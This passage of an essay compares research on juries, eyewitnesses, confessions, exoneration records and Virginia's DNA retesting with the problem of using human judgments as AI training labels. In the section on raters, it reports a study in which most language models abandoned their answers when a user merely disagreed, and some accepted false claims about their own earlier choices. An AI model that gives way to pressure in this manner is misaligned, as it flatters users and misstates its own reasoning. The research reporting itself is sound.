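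The two sets of findings are consistent because they concern confidence at different times. Confidence at the lineup reflects the strength of the memory. By the time of the trial, the witness may have talked to other witnesses, read the news and rehearsed with a prosecutor, which can all raise confidence without improving the memory. "I'm certain" can therefore be evidence when a police officer writes it down at the lineup, even if it is mostly presentation when the witness repeats it in court a year later.

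A model that learns from trial transcripts gets the confidence the witness expressed in court. If the file also contains the witness's first statement, keeping that statement and removing the courtroom one would be better than deleting every sign of confidence, at least where the police ran the lineup properly. Cutler and Penrod doubted that courts could limit jurors to the first statement, because jurors also judge a witness's confidence by their manner.

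### Confessions and paid informants

When researchers stage a crime, they know who did it and can check whether jurors are right. A mock trial with an invented defendant has no true answer to check against, but it can show how easily jurors are persuaded. The researcher changes one element of the case, keeps the rest fixed and counts the verdicts.

Kassin and Sukel (1997), in *Coerced Confessions and the Jury*, gave 85 psychology students the transcript of a murder trial. The defendant confessed under heavy pressure from interrogators in some versions, under light pressure in others, and not at all in a control version. The judge ruled the confession either admissible or inadmissible. The students saw the high-pressure confession as less voluntary, remembered the judge's ruling correctly, and said that this confession had influenced them less. Yet a confession raised the conviction rate even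 when the students saw it as coerced, when the judge had ruled it inadmissible, or when they said it had no effect on them.

Jurors can reasonably convict more often after a confession, since guilty people do confess, and even a coerced confession may carry some information. The problem is that these jurors discounted the coerced confession in their stated reasons but not, or not fully, in their verdicts. An auditor who asked them what had swayed them would have received a sincere but misleading answer.

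Jurors' general beliefs about confessions may have shifted since then, but perhaps not by enough. Palo Alto University's *When innocent confess* notes that potential jurors accept that false confessions sometimes happen but still generally think that people who confess are probably guilty. They also tend to see a high-pressure interrogation as less coercive when other evidence supports the confession. This is sensible if the other evidence is independent of the confession, but according to *Just as I Expected*, a study of how people perceive interrogations, a false confession can distort eyewitness identifications, support for an alibi, and even the analysis of fingerprints and DNA. A juror who treats such evidence as separate support for the confession may be counting the same mistake several times.

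Jailhouse informants are prisoners who testify that the defendant confessed to them, often in return for a shorter sentence or another reward, which gives them a reason to lie. In two experiments from 2008, Jeffrey Neuschatz and colleagues gave mock jurors a deliberately weak case. The Jury Expert (2014), a magazine for trial consultants, reports that 26 percent voted guilty when they heard no testimony about a confession, compared with 71 percent when a witness reported one. The witness was an informant, an accomplice or an ordinary member of the community, depending on the version.

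Telling jurors about the reward made no significant difference. In the second experiment, over 90 percent correctly recalled whether the witness had received one, so they had not overlooked it. But when asked why the witness had come forward, only 15 percent gave the reward or similar circumstances as the whole explanation. The rest at least partly cited something about the people involved, such as guilt or sympathy for the victim's family. The experiments were too small to rule out a modest effect of the reward, but such an effect would still leave most of the 45-point jump.

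A 2012 follow-up tested stronger warnings. Some jurors learned that the informant had testified in five or twenty earlier cases, and others heard an expert explain why such witnesses are unreliable. Neither warning changed the share of guilty verdicts. The information that should have corrected the jurors was in the transcript, so a model trained on their verdicts could learn to give such information little weight.

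### Telling lies from truths

Even if jurors can't tell mistaken witnesses from accurate ones, they might do better with liars, because mistaken witnesses usually believe what they say and their manner may not reveal the error. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without special aids or training. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 short statements, half of them lies.

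On average, people classified 54 percent of statements correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They accepted 61 percent of the true statements and 52 percent of the lies, so their judgments are a poor source of training labels. Bond and DePaulo make a fair point about psychology when they caution against dismissing this ability, since many well-known effects in social psychology are smaller.

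As with the two hypothetical courts, the error share depends on what fraction of claims are false. It was about 46 percent in these studies and would be 88 percent if nine in ten statements were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reexamines Bond and DePaulo's data in light of this problem. It considers people's bias toward belief and the even split between lies and truths that most experiments use, which would occur outside a laboratory only by coincidence.

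The errors also seem to fall more heavily on some people than others. Bond and DePaulo found that people appear deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, so an innocent defendant with a lot to lose may look like a liar. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) examined 66 behavioral cues across 153 groups of participants and found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect). Someone who fumbles through a true story is therefore at a disadvantage against someone who tells a false one smoothly.

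Professional experience doesn't seem to make people better at detecting lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reviewed 108 studies with 16,537 participants. Police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students, and people who felt sure of their judgments were not significantly more likely to be right.

### Raters who defend the answer they rejected

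Raters usually read text, so they have no body language to misread, but tone can still mislead them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that raters underestimate factual errors in answers with an assertive tone. This is close to the jury result on confident witnesses.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied how firmly a rater's choice is connected to any reason. Wu used a technique called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps what a person chose and checks whether the person notices. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13 percent of the swaps as they happened.

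Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and asked each of them to pick the better answer in 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a widely used training dataset. For half of the pairs, Wu then showed participants a single answer on a new page and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. For four of these pairs per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. For the rest, it showed the answer they had chosen.

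Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent. Thirty-nine of the 50 never objected. One participant was asked why Lucifer is called the morning star, and chose an answer that traced the name to the planet Venus over one that said Lucifer is a planet. When the page presented the rejected answer as the participant's choice, the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

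The 91 percent figure calls for caution because a swap counted as noticed only if the participant wrote that this was not the answer they had picked. People who noticed but said nothing counted as fooled. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterward. The page also showed one answer at a time, which made it harder for participants to compare the answer shown with the one they remembered.

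Wu argues that silent noticing makes no difference to a training pipeline, because a rater who notices but doesn't object produces the same data as one who is fooled. But nobody swaps answers in an ordinary pipeline, so the participants' original choices would have become the labels. The experiment therefore does not show that 91 percent of labels, or any other particular share, are wrong. It does show that a rater's written explanation is weak evidence of why the rater chose an answer, which is a problem for any developer who collects explanations as a quality check. Wu's more direct evidence about the labels is that the participants' original choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, when coin tosses would have matched about half.

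Wu also describes an older experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson that almost completely isolates the effect of presentation. Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and people instead described differences in quality that did not exist.

Language models have different weaknesses as raters than humans do. Wu had fifteen models judge 200 pairs of answers, then calmly and falsely told each model that it had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent of cases. Correcting it was fairly easy because the model's earlier choice was still in the conversation. When the first reply gave a choice without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, one of the nine, accepted 52 percent of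 the false attributions, up from 1.5 percent.

Open disagreement changed the models' answers far more often than a calmly stated mistake did. Wu reminded the models of their actual choice, said that the other answer was much better and suggested that they reconsider. Across the thirteen models with valid results, the median model switched 91 percent of the time, even though Wu gave no new argument. All fifteen models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may switch less often.

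### Describing a picture and judging it

Labels for the same material can change when the question changes. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* describes an experiment in which Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues showed people photographs of clothing and meals, along with posts from an online forum, and asked about them in two ways. One group described what they saw, such as whether a photograph contained a short skirt. The researchers then applied the rule themselves, counting a short skirt as a violation of an office dress code. Another group read the dress code and judged directly whether the outfit broke it.

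People were more likely to describe a forum post as containing negative comments about race, religion or another sensitive characteristic than to judge that it broke a rule against such comments. Models trained on the descriptions were therefore harsher than models trained on the judgments. The researchers suggest that labelers think about the consequences, because a wrong judgment can hurt somebody in a way that a factual error in a description would not.

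It isn't obvious which labels are better. If the rule bans short skirts and a skirt is short, a judge who allows it has made an exception that isn't in the rule. But "short" is vague, and a person who knows what the rule is for may apply it more sensibly than someone ticking a box marked "short". A developer who wants to know the facts should probably ask for a description, and one who wants to predict how people enforce the rule should ask for a judgment. If a developer uses one in place of the other, adding labelers won't fix the error, because they will all be answering the same wrong question.

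### Stakes, cross-examination and deliberation

A weakness of the mock-jury experiments is that the verdicts have no real consequences. Mock jurors are often students earning course credit, and they might concentrate harder if a real person's liberty depended on them. The lie-detection studies have the same weakness, since only about 12 percent of Bond and DePaulo's groups of judges had any special incentive to get the answers right.

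Higher stakes would very likely change how often people accept claims, as they seem to have done for the labelers who thought about consequences. It is less clear that people would get better at telling true claims from false ones. In the Bond and DePaulo studies where people caught more lies, they also wrongly rejected more truths. Results differed between studies mostly because people were more suspicious in some than in others. If the fear of jailing an innocent person works in the same way, real juries acquit more innocent defendants and more guilty ones, and their convictions are only somewhat more reliable.

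Using students probably does affect the totals. In the first of the 2008 informant experiments, students convicted significantly more often than members of the community did. But people outside universities also trust eyewitnesses too much. When Brigham and Bothwell described a staged theft to 90 registered voters in Florida, the voters guessed on average that 71 percent of identifications had been correct, when only 12.5 percent had been. Real jurors also talk about witnesses much as mock jurors do. In 1993 a Minnesota jury convicted Shaun Deckinga of two bank robberies that another man soon admitted, and jurors told a newspaper that the bank tellers had seemed very sure.

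Before trial, police also drop suspects who turn out to have been elsewhere, and prosecutors may avoid hesitant witnesses. This filtering lowers the error share but not the jurors' false-acceptance rate. Dropping hesitant witnesses could even make the jurors' task harder, because all the witnesses they hear then sound confident.

In 1989, Lindsay, Wells and O'Connor tried to make the trial more realistic. Witnesses to a staged crime testified in a courtroom one to five weeks later. A prosecutor prepared each witness for 15 to 25 minutes, then direct examination, cross-examination and more questions from the prosecutor followed. Half the lawyers had practised for an average of twelve years, and the rest were advanced law students. Recordings of the testimony were shown to 178 mock jurors. Of those who saw an accurate witness, 68 percent voted to convict, compared with 70 percent of those who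 saw a mistaken one. The lawyers' experience made no significant difference.

Cross-examination can make jurors worse at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. In a 1981 experiment, Wells and Leippe had an examiner point out a witness's errors about minor details of the scene. Without this tactic, 75 percent of jurors believed accurate witnesses and 71 percent believed mistaken ones. With it, belief in accurate witnesses fell to 38 percent, while belief in mistaken ones fell only to 58 percent. Witnesses who remembered the minor details well were, if anything, slightly less likely to have identified the right person, perhaps because they had been looking at the room instead of the thief's face.

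Deliberation looks more promising, although it is hard to say how much it helps. In *The Influence of Jailhouse Informant Testimony on Jury Deliberation* (2022), Golding, Neuschatz and colleagues put 291 students into juries of five or six and had them hear a summary of a fictional murder trial. Juries that heard informant testimony returned more guilty verdicts than juries that did not, so discussion did not remove the testimony's effect. But jurors who initially favored conviction were more likely to switch sides than those who initially favored acquittal. The informant was the main topic of discussion whether juries convicted or acquitted, but those that convicted treated the testimony as reliable and those that acquitted treated it as unreliable.

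That suggests deliberation lets doubts about a witness spread. But it may just make groups more lenient, and a study with a fictional defendant can't distinguish these explanations because there is no true verdict to compare with. A staged crime with deliberating juries would be a better test.

The objection about stakes is much weaker for raters. Wu's participants compared chatbot answers on a screen for modest pay, which is also what many raters do when their choices become training data. In either setting, a careless choice has little consequence for the person making it. Unlike jurors, raters also usually work alone, with no opposing lawyer to challenge a confident answer and no one to debate it with.

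## What exoneration records show about how false cases are accepted and later exposed

Staged crimes show how one mistaken witness or one coerced confession can mislead a jury. In real wrongful convictions, several things usually go wrong at once, and researchers don't know the truth in advance. The main evidence about these cases comes from lists of people whom officials later cleared. The largest is the American National Registry of Exonerations, which held 3,842 cases from 1989 to July 2026, as Oliva, Maw and Cummings note in the NYU School of Law conversation *Exoneration* (2026).

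Staff at the National Registry of Exonerations look for every overturned conviction that might qualify, according to the registry's *July 2025 Newsletter* (2025). They check each one against the conditions described earlier, and a further rule excludes some people whose guilt is clear. For example, the registry will not list a drug conviction that a court threw out over an illegal search if nobody disputes that the defendant knowingly had the drugs.

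Staff then write a summary of the case and apply dozens of codes, including six for factors that contributed to the conviction. They code a factor only when they have positive evidence of it, so the National Registry of Exonerations warns users to treat many totals as undercounts. Some codes are defined more narrowly than readers might expect. A false confession must be a statement to law enforcement, which excludes guilty pleas and anything a cellmate claims to have heard. Official misconduct includes withholding evidence, even unintentionally, but not lying to a suspect in custody.

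Europe had no comparable database until 2024. *European exonerations* (Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers, 2026) describes the first 144 cases in the new European registry, which come from 20 countries and exclude the United Kingdom. The table compares them with the American figures for 2024, from the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025), and for all years since 1989, from *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (Toglia, Helm and colleagues, 2026).

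| Contributing factor | US since 1989 (3,797 cases) | US in 2024 (147 cases) | Europe (144 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury or false accusation | 65% | 72% | 33% |
| Official misconduct | 61% | 71% | 17% |
| False or misleading forensic evidence | 29% | 29% | 25% |
| Inadequate legal defence | 28% | 33% | not coded |
| Mistaken identification | 27% | 26% | 24% |
| False confession | 13% | 15% | 35% |

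The columns add up to more than 100 percent because about 80 percent of the American cases, and a third of the European ones, involve more than one factor. Levy (2026), in *National Registry*, quotes the registry's latest report, which puts the American share for misconduct at 72 percent in 2025. The share for forensic evidence jumped to 40 percent, though the number of such cases fell from 44 to 39.

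False confession ranks first in Europe, with 51 cases, but this may reflect the registry as much as European policing. All its founders specialise in false confessions and, as they acknowledge, may hear about such cases more often. They work from public sources such as newspapers, podcasts and published rulings, which often leave out misconduct, so they think their figure for misconduct is almost certainly too low. The American total includes more than 200 people convicted over drugs and weapons planted by the Chicago police sergeant Ronald Watts and fellow officers. The European category of false accusation includes sincere false memories as well as lies, yet its share is still only half the American one.

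### What each factor leaves in the file

A lie can supply the evidence that a weak case lacks. No eyewitness or physical evidence linked Gilbert Merritt to a 2001 murder in Norfolk, Virginia, but an acquaintance testified that Merritt had admitted involvement. The acquaintance later withdrew this and accused a detective of coercion. In Minneapolis, a man from the neighbourhood told police he was certain he had seen Sherman Townsend running from a burgled house. Years later, in prison, the man told Townsend he had committed the burglary himself. Transcripts record false testimony in the same form as honest testimony, so they show a model only that the witness sounded sure.

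The most common form of official misconduct is failing to give the defence favourable evidence, which happened in 95 of the 147 American cases in 2024 and 55 of the 97 in 2025. The prosecution's case is then persuasive because evidence is missing from it. Elvis Brooks spent 42 years in prison for a fatal shooting in a New Orleans bar before a prosecutor admitted to not having turned over key fingerprint evidence (Webster, 2026, *He's Eligible for Up to $480,000 After Being Wrongly Imprisoned*). The trial file would have shown no sign that anything was missing. A model might find such evidence if it had the complete police and prosecution files, but no model could find it by reading only what the jury heard.

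Mistaken identification is convincing because the witness usually believes it. The case file tends to hold some evidence of the mistake. It may include the witness's first description or the photographs the witness chose from, and a reader can check whether the suspect stood out. But if an officer told the witness whom to pick, probably nobody wrote that down.

Juror experiments suggest that confessions are persuasive because people find it hard to imagine admitting to a crime they did not commit. Sandra Hemme was 20 when she confessed to a murder in Missouri in 1980. She pleaded guilty and served more than 43 years in prison. Her lawyer never investigated the mental health problems that could have shown the confession to be false.

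A case file may include a confession but not the reasons to doubt it, unless police recorded the whole interrogation. A reader can't rely on signs of abuse to identify a false confession either. Registry staff found false confessions in 22 of the exonerations from 2024 but misconduct in the exoneree's interrogation in only nine, so at least 13 of the false-confession cases had no recorded misconduct of that kind.

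Misleading forensic evidence is the easiest of these to catch on paper, because a laboratory report states its method and conclusion, which a later expert can review. Courts once accepted bite-mark and microscopic hair comparisons that researchers have since largely discredited, and a reader who knows this can discount them in an old file. A model trained on the old verdicts would instead learn to credit them, because juries found them convincing. Some forensic errors are still hidden, because a report may not mention what the examiner had heard about the case. Schneider and colleagues cite an experiment in which fingerprint experts reached different conclusions after hearing information that bore on a suspect's guilt.

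Poor defence work may be the hardest to see, since it consists largely of things a lawyer did not do. For that reason, the European registry doesn't code it.

### How the errors came to light

Most American exonerations do not involve DNA, although DNA made exonerations famous. Some figures below describe the evidence and others describe who helped, so one case can appear in several rows.

| Route | Where known | Share of exonerations |
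|---|---|---|
| DNA testing | US since 1989 | 17% |
| DNA testing | Europe, where a crime had occurred | 22% |
| Accuser withdrew the claim | US child sexual abuse cases | 49% |
| Withheld evidence found | US in 2024 | 65% |
| Conviction integrity unit took part | US in 2024 | 42% |
| Innocence organisation took part | US in 2024 | 36% |
| Formal review body took part | Europe | 8% |

Even the 17 percent figure relies on a broad definition, because the American registry applies its DNA code when test results were one factor in establishing the facts. The Innocence Project's *Research Resources* page reserves the term "DNA exoneration" for cases in which the results settled the question of innocence and were central to the person's release. The figure for withheld evidence is also limited. Staff can record such evidence only if somebody found it, but a court may have cleared the person for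 another reason.

The figure on recantations, or withdrawn accusations, comes from *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* (2026), in which Denne, Sullivan and Neal coded the registry's summaries of all 339 such cases. These exonerations depend on recantation more than most, because often only the child and the accused know what happened and there is no medical evidence. DNA contributed to 35 of the exonerations.

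A conviction integrity unit, an independent innocence organisation or both took part in 63 percent of exonerations in 2024. The two worked together on 22 cases. Some of those people might have won without this help, but few prisoners can find the old file, trace the witnesses and pay for the tests on their own.

A formal review body took part in only 12 of the 144 European cases. Most of the rest depended on lawyers and others who took up a particular case, and the average wait from conviction to exoneration was nearly 12 years. England and Wales have had a public review body since the 1990s, the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a conviction back to the appeal courts. Toglia and colleagues report that courts quashed 260 convictions after such referrals, which is most of the cases in the British registry. A country with a body that looks for wrongful convictions will find more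 of them. Germany accounts for 33 of the European cases, and it seems unlikely that British courts make so many more mistakes than German ones.

### Why the count is not an error rate

By April 2026, the American registry had recorded 97 exonerations for 2025, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since the one for 2013, according to Levy's *National Registry of Exonerations* (2026), which quotes the report. The total for 2013 was 87, which was a record at the time, according to the National Registry of Exonerations' *Exonerations in 2013* (2014). Neither total measures how many innocent people courts had convicted.

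The year-to-year changes come largely from clusters of drug cases. The biggest peak, in 2022, included 105 drug exonerations, 99 of them in Cook County, Illinois, where Watts had worked. Seventeen of the 26 Texas exonerations in 2024 involved Gerald Goines, a former Houston narcotics officer. An earlier peak, in 2016, came at the end of four years in which the conviction integrity unit in Harris County, which includes Houston, found that many people, like McKelvey, had pleaded guilty before the laboratory tested the supposed drugs. The peaks reflect when someone discovered the problem, often years after the convictions. Totals also grow after publication, and staff have since added eleven cases to the 147 first reported for 2024.

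Schneider and colleagues found no publicly documented exonerations in Portugal, Belgium or Croatia for convictions since 1970. Other researchers have identified 28 Belgian exonerations between 1830 and 1963, so the lack of recent cases probably doesn't mean that Belgian courts stopped making mistakes.

A low count of exonerations can therefore mislead as easily as a high one. Pacific Research Institute's *Bearing False Witness* gives California's average of about eight exonerations a year and its prison population of roughly 95,500. Dividing one by the other to get a tiny error rate assumes that somebody finds every wrongful conviction. The cases people do find are also unusual. Murder makes up 39 percent of the American exoneration registry, partly because a long sentence gives a prisoner and a lawyer time and motive to keep going. An innocent person who serves three months for theft will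 rarely find anyone to reopen the case. Estimating the share of convictions that are wrong requires checking a whole batch of them, whether or not anyone has complained, as officials in Virginia and Harris County later did.

### Exoneration as a second verdict

A developer might still hope to use exonerations as corrected labels, by training a model to pick out the convictions most likely to be wrong. But somebody decided each exoneration, and the decision follows the same arithmetic as the original verdict. Among convictions with features x, let e(x) be the error share, d(x) the chance that reviewers clear an innocent person, and g(x) the chance that they clear a guilty one. Then

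P(exonerated | x) = d(x)e(x) + g(x)(1 − e(x)).

The model learns the share of convicted people who are exonerated, which depends on how often reviewers find the innocent. Suppose that 5 percent of convicted people are innocent in each of two groups of cases, and that reviewers never clear anyone guilty. In the first group, the police kept biological evidence, and reviewers clear 20 percent of the innocent. In the second, no biological evidence survives, and they clear 1 percent. The model would score the first group at 1 percent and the second at 0.05 percent, a twentyfold difference, even though both groups have the same share of innocent people. Prisoners in the second group would look more likely to be guilty only because there was no evidence left to test.

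Reviewers who are very good at telling innocent people from guilty ones can still produce a list of exonerations with many errors, because far more convicted people are guilty than innocent. If 500 of 10,000 convicted people are innocent, and reviewers clear 20 percent of the innocent and 1 percent of the guilty, they clear 100 innocent people and 95 guilty ones. Nobody knows the real rates, but the rate for guilty people is probably far lower than 1 percent, because courts use procedural grounds to reject most requests to reopen a conviction, without hearing the new evidence.

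Recantation is probably the clearest example of evidence that persuades reviewers without establishing the truth. When a child withdraws an accusation, the case for conviction may collapse. Yet Denne and colleagues cite research showing that children also recant when the abuse was real, particularly when the accused is a parental figure and the child has little emotional support. A model trained on exonerations would learn to treat recantation as strong evidence of innocence, so it would give its highest innocence scores to some guilty parents whose families had pressed the child to recant.

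Other features of the case might not correct this. Denne and colleagues found that exonerated cases looked much like cases in which investigators had substantiated the abuse, with similar patterns of delayed disclosure and repeated alleged abuse. They compared their cases with earlier published research rather than with a matched sample, so they may have missed differences. Still, if true and false accusations do look alike in the case records, a model can learn little from them beyond what the reviewers found convincing.

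The registry's contributing factors can also depend on what a reviewer believed. If a reviewer believes a recantation, the defendant goes free, and registry staff may then code the original testimony as perjury. If the recantation was the lie, both the exoneration and the perjury code are wrong, yet they appear to support each other. The 65 percent figure for perjury therefore partly reflects which recantations reviewers believed.

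### The dispute over what an exoneration proves

Paul Cassell, an American law professor and former federal judge, has long argued that published lists of wrongful convictions include people who were probably guilty. The registry's definition of an exoneration can include such people. Patricia Cummings, who ran the conviction integrity unit in Philadelphia, gives the example of a case in which a judge orders a new trial because of racial discrimination in jury selection and prosecutors then drop the charges. If the defence also filed a witness's recantation, the registry may count the case as an exoneration even though no court ever examined the recantation.

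Prosecutors have made the same objection about particular people. Louisiana's attorney general, Liz Murrill, has maintained that 22 of the 23 people who sought compensation after judges threw out their convictions did not sufficiently prove their innocence. One of them is Elvis Brooks, whom Murrill still considers guilty. In Chicago, State's Attorney Eileen O'Neill Burke is opposing petitions for certificates of innocence, which help people find jobs and housing (Hinkel and Glascock, 2026, *Cook County prosecutor fights to block exonerated people from clearing their names*).

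The most forceful version came in June 2026 from the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, in the case of Lavar Brown, whom juries had convicted of two murders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Philadelphia District Attorney's Office agreed in 2021 that Brown should have a new trial for one of the murders, because his trial lawyers never received a witness's earlier statements. The office still believed he was probably involved in that killing. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the court found that the existing record did not justify a new trial, and that the office had itself withheld evidence from the judge and submitted a false statement of fact.

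The Pennsylvania Supreme Court (2026) had a concern beyond Brown, which was that an unreliable concession by a prosecutor creates a substantial risk that a court will grant relief by mistake. When the prosecution and the defence agree, no one in court has a reason to test the claim. The office had made at least 120 concessions since 2018, and the court now requires judges to give the state attorney general a chance to intervene before they rule on another.

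The critics are right that an exoneration does not prove innocence, but that does not mean the people whose exonerations they challenge are guilty. Toglia and colleagues argue that listed cases tend to involve strong signs of innocence because of the registries' entry rules and the strictness of appeal courts. Murrill has opposed payment even to men cleared by DNA evidence, so such opposition is not a reliable guide to the facts either. Opposition in court is also a limited safeguard, since many exonerees were convicted at contested trials. An office that could never concede an error would leave more innocent people in prison. Fair and Just Prosecution's *41 Current and Former Criminal Justice Leaders File Amicus Brief* describes a brief in the Brown case in which 41 current and former justice officials argued that prosecutors have a duty to admit and correct past errors.

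Part of the disagreement is over what "exoneration" should mean. Emily Maw, who reviewed convictions for the New Orleans prosecutor's office, wants it to mean only that the state can no longer prove guilt. Cummings objects that this would put people who have been proved innocent under the same label as everyone else. Texas courts partly avoid this confusion by requiring clear and convincing evidence of innocence before they grant relief on that ground, but most states don't allow such a claim. The same evidence could therefore lead to a finding of innocence in Texas and a dismissal without explanation elsewhere.

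For training data, the descriptions used by Cummings's old unit are better than a single label. Its case profiles described some people as "likely innocent", others as having "affirmative evidence of innocence", and others as raising only "the possibility of innocence". A dataset that labels all of these people "exonerated" loses the most useful part of the record. Keeping the original descriptions and the reason for each at least lets a developer separate a DNA result that excludes the defendant from a recantation that nobody tested.

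## How often convictions prove wrong when the evidence is retested

Virginia officials retested old evidence from hundreds of convictions, whether or not anyone had claimed the prisoner was innocent. Most exonerations begin with such a claim. The officials could do this retesting only because one laboratory analyst had kept samples of the evidence in the case files.

Mary Jane Burton tested blood and other body fluids as a serologist at the state crime laboratory from 1973 until the late 1980s. DNA testing was not yet available, so she mostly determined blood types. A blood type can rule a suspect out but can't identify anyone, since 45 percent of people are type O and 41 percent are type A. Burton attached swab heads and snippets of cloth to the worksheets in the paper files, and used them in court to show jurors what she had tested. Almost all the other biological evidence from that period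 is gone.

In 2001, a prisoner's request for a DNA test led staff to the samples. Early tests cleared several people, and the governor eventually ordered a search of every file. *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction* (Roman, Walsh and colleagues, 2012) describes how staff narrowed down more than 534,000 files. About 3,000 contained samples, 2,100 of those named a suspect, and 740 of those had led to a felony conviction. The federal grant for the testing was limited to homicides and sexual assaults, which left 634 cases. Some of these cases had several defendants, so the final sample was 715 convictions.

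Arizona took part in the same federal program but tested evidence only for prisoners who asked. Virginia also tested evidence from the cases of people who had pleaded guilty, died or never protested, and it counted the convictions that DNA confirmed as well as those it undermined. Its results can therefore be used to estimate the share of convictions that were wrong.

### From 715 convictions to 11.6 percent

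A private laboratory tried to extract a DNA profile from each sample and compare it with the convicted person's. In about two thirds of the convictions, the test gave no usable result. Only 23 of the 293 convictions for homicide without a sexual assault had a usable result, so the researchers concentrated on cases with a sexual assault. In 33 of those 422 convictions, the DNA excluded the convicted person in a way that supported innocence. That is 8 percent of the 422, or 15 percent of the 227 with a usable result.

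These figures relied mainly on laboratory files, which often didn't show how a stain was connected to the crime. Another man's stain on clothing, for example, means little if the clothing was unrelated to the assault. For *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions* (2017), Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues therefore sought the original court files from 56 courthouses, seven of which no longer had them. Where the DNA had excluded the convicted person and the court file added something new, five researchers reviewed the conviction separately and then agreed on a classification. They removed a case from the exonerating group if the file contained a probable explanation other than innocence.

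In one such case, a man had been convicted of rape along with a co-defendant. The court file showed that the co-defendant had pleaded guilty and testified that both men took part. The man had confessed to attempted rape, and a urologist had testified that he might have been impotent at the time, which could explain why none of his DNA was found. In another case, a man had pleaded guilty to statutory rape, but the file showed that he had first denied any contact with the victim and that the victim had hesitated at the lineup. The researchers kept that case in the exonerating group.

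Walsh and colleagues write that they moved 14 convictions out of the group, although the totals in their table fall by only 12, from 43 to 31. None moved the other way. Reading the court files was clearly better than guessing what a stain meant, but it made the check less independent, because a confession and a co-defendant's testimony helped persuade the court and both can be false.

After this review, the sample contained 430 convictions with a sexual assault. DNA testing produced a usable result in 231 of them and supported exoneration in 29 of those 231, or 12.6 percent. Newer cases and rape convictions were more likely to produce a usable result, so the 231 differed somewhat from the rest. Giving more weight to the under-represented kinds of case lowered the estimate for all 430 to 11.6 percent.

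This adjustment accounts only for the age of the case and the type of offense. It assumes that, among cases alike in both respects, convictions were wrong equally often whether or not retesting gave an answer. The unweighted figures show how much the estimate depends on the 199 unusable cases.

| Assumption about the 199 unusable cases | Wrongful convictions among the 430 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None were wrong | 29 | 6.7% |
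| Wrong half as often as the usable cases | 41 | 9.6% |
| Wrong as often as the usable cases | 54 | 12.6% |
| All were wrong | 228 | 53% |

The top and bottom rows are very unlikely. Tests often failed for mundane reasons, such as too little DNA or no sample from the convicted person for comparison. But some may have failed because there was never any DNA to find, as would happen if the rape was invented. The share of wrongful convictions could therefore be higher among the unusable cases than among the usable ones. Even without this problem, a sample of 231 has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

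The estimates by Walsh and colleagues are not necessarily an upper bound, although the researchers suggest treating them as one because some of the 29 people may have been guilty. DNA can reveal only certain mistakes. If a defendant admitted having sex with the accuser but said it was consensual, his DNA would match whether or not he was guilty, and the researchers did not reclassify any conviction in which the DNA matched.

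They also added five exonerations that preceded the statewide testing and helped inspire it. These cases came from similar Burton files and would have qualified if they hadn't already been tested, which lessens the concern that adding them reintroduces the selection problem the project was meant to avoid. If all five involved a sexual assault, dropping them would lower the unweighted figure to 24 in 226, or 10.6 percent.

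The law professor Samuel Gross (2017), in *New Study Estimates Rate of False Convictions at 11.6%*, considers the research highly important but thinks the 11.6% estimate may be too high. Some of the excluded men may have been guilty. Prosecutors may also have won many convictions without sending any evidence to the laboratory, and if those defendants were less often innocent, the rate for all rape and murder convictions would be lower. Gross thinks the research adds to a growing consensus that between 1 and 5 percent of serious felony convictions in the United States are wrong.

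The mix of rape cases could also raise the estimate. Roman and colleagues warn that their sample may contain too many attacks by strangers, where the victim is more likely to identify the wrong man. DNA testing before trial now tends to catch these mistakes. As Gross points out, they would be much less likely today, but most crimes leave no DNA to test, and convictions for those crimes are no more reliable than before.

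### The analyst who saved the samples

After her death, Burton became known as a hero whose files had helped free 13 men. In 2023, the podcast *Admissible: Shreds of Evidence* reported allegations that she had altered evidence to help police and prosecutors. She might therefore have caused some of the wrongful convictions that her files later exposed, according to Axios' *Virginia crime lab scientist who was hailed as a hero faces allegations* (2023).

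The main accuser, whom a Connecticut Public broadcast (2023) identifies as Demas, complained to the laboratory's leaders and filed an unsuccessful lawsuit in the 1970s. Reporters found paperwork that they said supported her account, including a changed result that meant the police suspect could no longer be ruled out. Deanne Dabbs, a former colleague of Burton, knew of problems with Burton's work but nothing as serious as changed results. The Virginia Department of Forensic Science's *SAC Review Allegations List* includes a rape case in which Burton allegedly changed a result to implicate a co-defendant.

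The official findings so far are more limited. Jenkins, the department's lawyer, reports in the presentation *MJB Cases* that a subcommittee of the department's scientific advisers was mainly concerned about Burton's work in the cases of Winston Scott and Marvin Grimm, who have since been exonerated. The subcommittee told the department to notify prosecutors, police and convicted people about its concerns. These findings mean that Burton's work needs checking, but they don't establish that she deliberately falsified results.

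Jenkins also reports that Burton did some of the analysis in the cases of nine, and possibly ten, of the 13 people cleared through the testing project. Innocence organizations list misleading forensic evidence as a factor in three of these cases. Shawn Armbrust, who directs the Mid-Atlantic Innocence Project, examined Burton's role in eight cases that ended in execution and did not find that it had affected the results, according to WHRO's *Landmark DNA case is among Virginia executions being examined in review* (2026).

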